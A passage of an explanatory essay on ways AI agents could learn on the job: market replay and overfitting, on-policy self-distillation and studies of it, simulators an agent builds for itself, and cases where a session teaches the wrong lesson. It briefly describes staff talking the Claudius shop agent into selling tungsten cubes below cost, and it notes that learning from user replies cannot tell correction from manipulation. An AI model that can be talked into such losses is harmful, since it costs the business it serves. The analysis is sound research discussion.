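Financial markets keep detailed records, so a developer can let an agent trade on past prices. The simulator calculates a profit from the recorded prices and the agent's orders, and the developer uses that profit as the reward for updating the policy. The developer can reset the replay exactly, run thousands of copies, and simulate years of trading in minutes.

However, the recorded prices don't change in response to the agent's trades. Suppose a share rose from $20.00 to $20.20 one morning. An agent that bought 100 shares at the start and sold them at the end would have made about $20 without affecting the market much. In a replay, an agent that did the same with a million shares would make $200,000. In the real market, buying that many shares would have raised the price and selling them would have lowered it. If the agent had paid $20.15 on average and received $20.05,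 it would have lost $100,000. Replay is therefore a reasonable guide for small trades in busy markets but a poor one for large trades.

Repeated testing creates another problem, because some worthless strategy will eventually look excellent by luck. Traders often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. With *T* years of data, the yearly ratio has a standard error of about 1/√*T* from luck alone. If an agent tests 1,000 unrelated, worthless strategies on one year of prices, the best will have a ratio of about 3.2 on average, which would be outstanding if it were real. With ten years of prices, the best will still average about 1.

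A developer can test the winning strategy on a period that the agent hasn't seen, but only a few times, because using the results to choose between strategies turns that period into training data. Past periods can also be a misleading test for language models, since a model trained on text about the crash of March 2020 may use that information to sell in February 2020.

Live trading avoids these problems but takes a long time to show whether a strategy works. By the usual statistical standards, confirming that a strategy beats a safe investment takes about (2.8/*S*)² years, where *S* is its true Sharpe ratio. That is nearly eight years for a ratio of 1 and about a month for a ratio of 10, though only some very fast trading could plausibly reach a ratio of 10. Patel lists day trading among the skills that nobody can farm, but very frequent, small trades come fairly close to Tab's suggestions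 in speed and number. The main difference is that rivals compete for the same profits, so a pattern may vanish once enough of them find it.

In Alpha Arena, a contest in late 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave each of six leading language models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Two made money and four lost money, with results ranging from a gain of about 22% to a loss of more than 60%. The largest losses show that some of the models took enormous risks, but the ranking is weak evidence of skill, because a good trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would still lose money in about 41% of periods that short. The contest tested existing models, so it doesn't show whether practice on past prices would have helped them.

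### Moving a session into the parameters

A model can learn a lot during a session without changing its parameters, because what happened stays in its context window. But this takes a great deal of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, while its parameters hold about 0.075 bits for each token of its training text. That is a 35-million-fold difference. The model also loses what it learned when the session ends.

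On-policy self-distillation is meant to keep the lessons without the transcript. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a copy of the student that can also see the session. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own answers instead of copying the teacher's. The procedure works like this:

1. The model works through a session, and the developer keeps the transcript or a summary of its lessons, *c*.
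2. The student receives a task *x* without seeing *c*, and writes an answer.
3. The teacher sees both *x* and *c*, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rates it more probable than the student did, and less likely if the teacher rates it less probable.

In symbols, training minimises

KL(π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*))

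where π_θ is the student and π(· | *x*, *c*) is the teacher. A token *w*, coming after the text *h*, gets the score

*a* = log π(*w* | *h*, *c*) − log π_θ(*w* | *h*)

The café agent in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Asked how many eggs to buy, the student might give "120" a probability of 30% and "none" 5%. The teacher, which has the baristas' explanation about the stove in its context, might give "120" 1% and "none" 80%. The token "120" would then score log(0.01/0.30), or −3.4, if the student wrote it, and "none" would score log(0.80/0.05), or +2.8. After enough training, the student should stop ordering eggs even without the conversation in its context.

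Nobody has to grade the answer, because the difference between student and teacher replaces the reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, explain why this can work. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best new policy π* is proportional to π_old · exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward. Turning this around gives

*r* = β log(π*/π_old) + a constant

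so anyone who knew the best policy could work out the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues put the teacher in place of π*. They call this the "In-Context Assumption", that a model with a good example in view behaves much as the best policy would.

The researchers tested the assumption on tasks that required choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of them unaided and 100% when shown an expert's example. In another experiment, they taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 89% of direct questions correctly, compared with 80% for a model that had learned by imitating written answers. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. One model also learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, which is important for an agent that is supposed to keep learning while in use.

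### What the method has achieved so far

With self-distillation, a model can learn more from a failed attempt than it would from a pass-or-fail result alone. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues gave the teacher the error messages from failed programs, along with a successful attempt if the model had produced one. The trained model scored 48.8% on a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

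The method can also work when every attempt fails and GRPO learns nothing. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts. The teacher usually couldn't solve these problems at first, but its comments on each failure were apparently good enough to move the student gradually towards a solution.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to learning from ordinary use, because it uses a user's next message as feedback on the model's previous answer. If the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the teacher, given that message, lowers the probability of the unnecessary words in that answer. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one model's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9% to 85.0%, with small gains on several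 other tests.

Adapting to one person went much faster. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual replies, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. This partly answers Patel's point that online learning has not yet taught models different things for different users. But another language model played the user, and the original model already knew how to write briefly, so it only needed to learn which style to use. That takes far less information than learning a new job.

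*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence of turning experience into written notes and then into parameter updates. The models played small puzzle games without knowing the rules, wrote down what they had learned, and then trained on those notes by self-distillation. On one game, training with raw transcripts raised a model's success rate from 7.5% to 7.8%, while training with its notes raised it to 21.4%. On another game, a different model did better after training with its own notes (31.1%) than with a larger model's notes (22.7%).

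These models learned without a reward, but they had plenty of experience to learn from. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 samples of play, on boards as small as three squares by three. At one sample per working day, a café manager would need about five years to collect 1,280.

### When the session teaches the wrong lesson

Self-distillation assumes that what the model learned from the session is true. Suppose the café's agent gives away biscuits in a week when a nearby festival doubles the number of customers, and the agent concludes that free biscuits attract people. With that session in its context, the teacher recommends free biscuits, and training makes the student recommend them too. The training loss falls just as it would if the lesson were correct.

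The teacher scores every token, so one session can produce thousands of training signals. Patel counts this as an advantage over a single reward at the end, and it does speed up learning. But the festival happened only once, and scoring more tokens adds no evidence about what brought the customers in.

The choice of lesson matters. For agents that take many steps, *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives the teacher the next observation, the final result and a written diagnosis of what went wrong. Leaving out the observation and the result lowered the score by 1 point, while giving the teacher only the observation lowered it by 4.5. The diagnosis therefore supplied most of the benefit, and a wrong one could do a lot of harm. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) likewise found that a step-by-step critique of the student's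 own reasoning led to scores 5.27 points higher than a correct solution did.

A model can learn bad habits even from a teacher with correct information. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to train five models that normally reason at length before answering, and gave the teacher full solutions to the mathematics problems. All five got worse on difficult contest problems. The smallest model's average score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The same model instead improved to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that hadn't seen the solutions, and fell to 35.0% when that teacher had seen them.

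The likely reason is that a teacher who knows the answer has no need to hesitate. It gave low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often appear where a model notices a mistake, and the students then used them less. Training an agent on its review of a finished campaign could cause a similar problem. Knowing who won makes the right decisions look obvious, so the training could discourage the checking needed in the next campaign.

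How easily a mistake spreads from teacher to student also depends on the training objective. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end about a fifth of their lists one item early, an error their students almost never made. With the objective above, the students' error rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points over 42 updates. When the researchers swapped student and teacher in the objective, it rose by 13 to 23 points. The original version slows the spread of unfamiliar errors because it gives little weight to anything the student rarely writes. Some students still picked up the error with longer training, and students that had occasionally made it beforehand picked it up within the 42 updates.

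Li and colleagues used separate teachers, so self-distillation may behave differently. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the swapped version worked best in their experiments. A developer may therefore have to choose between helping the model learn good lessons quickly and preventing it from learning bad ones.

Some methods try to check a lesson before teaching it. *ReTeach* (2026) has the model reflect on a failure and try again, then weights the lesson according to whether the new attempt succeeds. This is a sensible test for a mathematics problem, but in the café it would mean repeating the same week without the biscuits, which a real business can't do. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes another method, GATES, which checks whether several of the teacher's reasoning attempts agree. That would catch careless errors, but the attempts could all attribute the result to the biscuits if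 the teacher had no information about the festival.

People can also teach the wrong lesson deliberately. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell a helpful correction from attempted manipulation. When Anthropic's staff talked the shopkeeping agent Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost, the damage was limited to those sales. If Claudius had been learning from its customers' replies, it might have become more generous to everyone afterwards because those customers were delighted.

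Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an agent for a week and then give it a thumbs up or down, and that the agent would learn from the approved weeks. This would filter out weeks that went obviously wrong, but the festival week would probably get a thumbs up.

### Practice in a simulator the model builds

Patel's more speculative proposal, which he calls "dreaming", is for a model to turn its experience into a simulator and practise there. The developer would use real observations to make the simulator predict them better, and would update the policy to earn more reward inside the simulator. A user might end a session by telling the agent to "dream", and the developer would then use a lot of computing power to rehearse that user's work.

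The standard example is EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play on each. Like its predecessor, MuZero, it learned an internal model of each game and used it to search through possible moves. MuZero trained its model only to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves, which are a few numbers per step. EfficientZero learned much more from each step of real play because it also had to predict an internal summary of the next screen, which contains at least a few hundred numbers, and compare that prediction with the screen that actually appeared.

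According to an estimate quoted in a 2021 debate between the AI researchers Christiano and Yudkowsky, a data-efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to match EfficientZero. Christiano suspected that EfficientZero's true advantage was larger, but doubted that it mattered much, because most of the task is learning to interpret the screen and people don't learn these games that way. The comparison with people also leaves out the games EfficientZero simulated internally, which Patel estimates at dozens for every step in the real game.

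Atari games suit this approach unusually well because their rules never change, they restart on demand, and each real move immediately shows whether the prediction was right. But a learned simulator can't predict what is in parts of a game that the agent has never reached, and the program's successor still did badly on several games that required long exploration.

Language models can simulate a much wider range of tasks. DreamGym, a 2025 project by researchers at Meta and several universities, trains agents against a language model that reasons about how a website or household would respond to each action, guided by records of real attempts. Where usable simulators already existed, its agents performed about as well as agents trained in them by ordinary reinforcement learning. Coding agents can also write a simulator as a program, as they do for cloned websites, and the program's behaviour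 is repeatable and easier to inspect.

These successes involve computers and simple physical settings. Cursor's engineers have excellent copies of the computers on which Composer runs, but they still train it on live use because, they write, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Voters are also hard to simulate.

Practice can also make a simulator's errors more harmful. Suppose the café's agent invents 1,000 plans that would all earn the same in reality, and its simulator's estimate of each plan's monthly profit is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $500. The plan that looks best will seem about $1,600 a month more profitable than it is, because choosing the highest estimate favors plans with large overestimates. *The Tail and the Judge*, a thesis on reinforcement learning, describes the general danger as a judge that is "wrong precisely where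 it matters". Small errors at each step can also add up over a long plan, which is consistent with the simulation lemma.

A developer can limit the damage by having the agent practise for only a few simulated steps at a time and often comparing its predictions with reality. EfficientZero can make that comparison at every move. The café's agent can check its sales predictions each evening, but a campaign might have to wait until November to check its predictions about voters. Until then, a simulated electorate reflects only the model's existing assumptions, and if Reed is right, some of the data the model needs doesn't exist yet. Simulated practice could still help an agent work out the consequences of things it has already seen, such as how many loaves to order when deliveries come twice a week.

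### How the methods compare

The entries below are rough judgements about work like running a café or a campaign.

| Method | Delay | Real outcomes needed | Dependence on people's reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled live feedback | Minutes to hours | Up to millions, all of a similar kind | Learns from real reactions, but they must come quickly |
| Replay of records | Almost none in training, but up to years to confirm | One recorded history, used many times | Fails if the agent's actions would have changed what others did |
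| Self-distillation | One session, from minutes to weeks | Dozens to thousands in experiments so far | Learns from the reactions in the session, including misleading ones |
| Self-built simulator | Little in training, but real time to correct its errors | Enough to build the simulator and keep correcting it | Has to predict them |

A company with many similar branches, such as a chain of 500 cafés, could combine these methods. Its model could use a simulator to pick a few promising ideas, try each in a random selection of cafés, and use self-distillation to keep only the lessons that held across them. A festival near one café would hardly affect the comparison. A company with a single café would have to wait many ordinary weeks to learn whether an idea worked, and a Senate candidate has only one election day to learn from.
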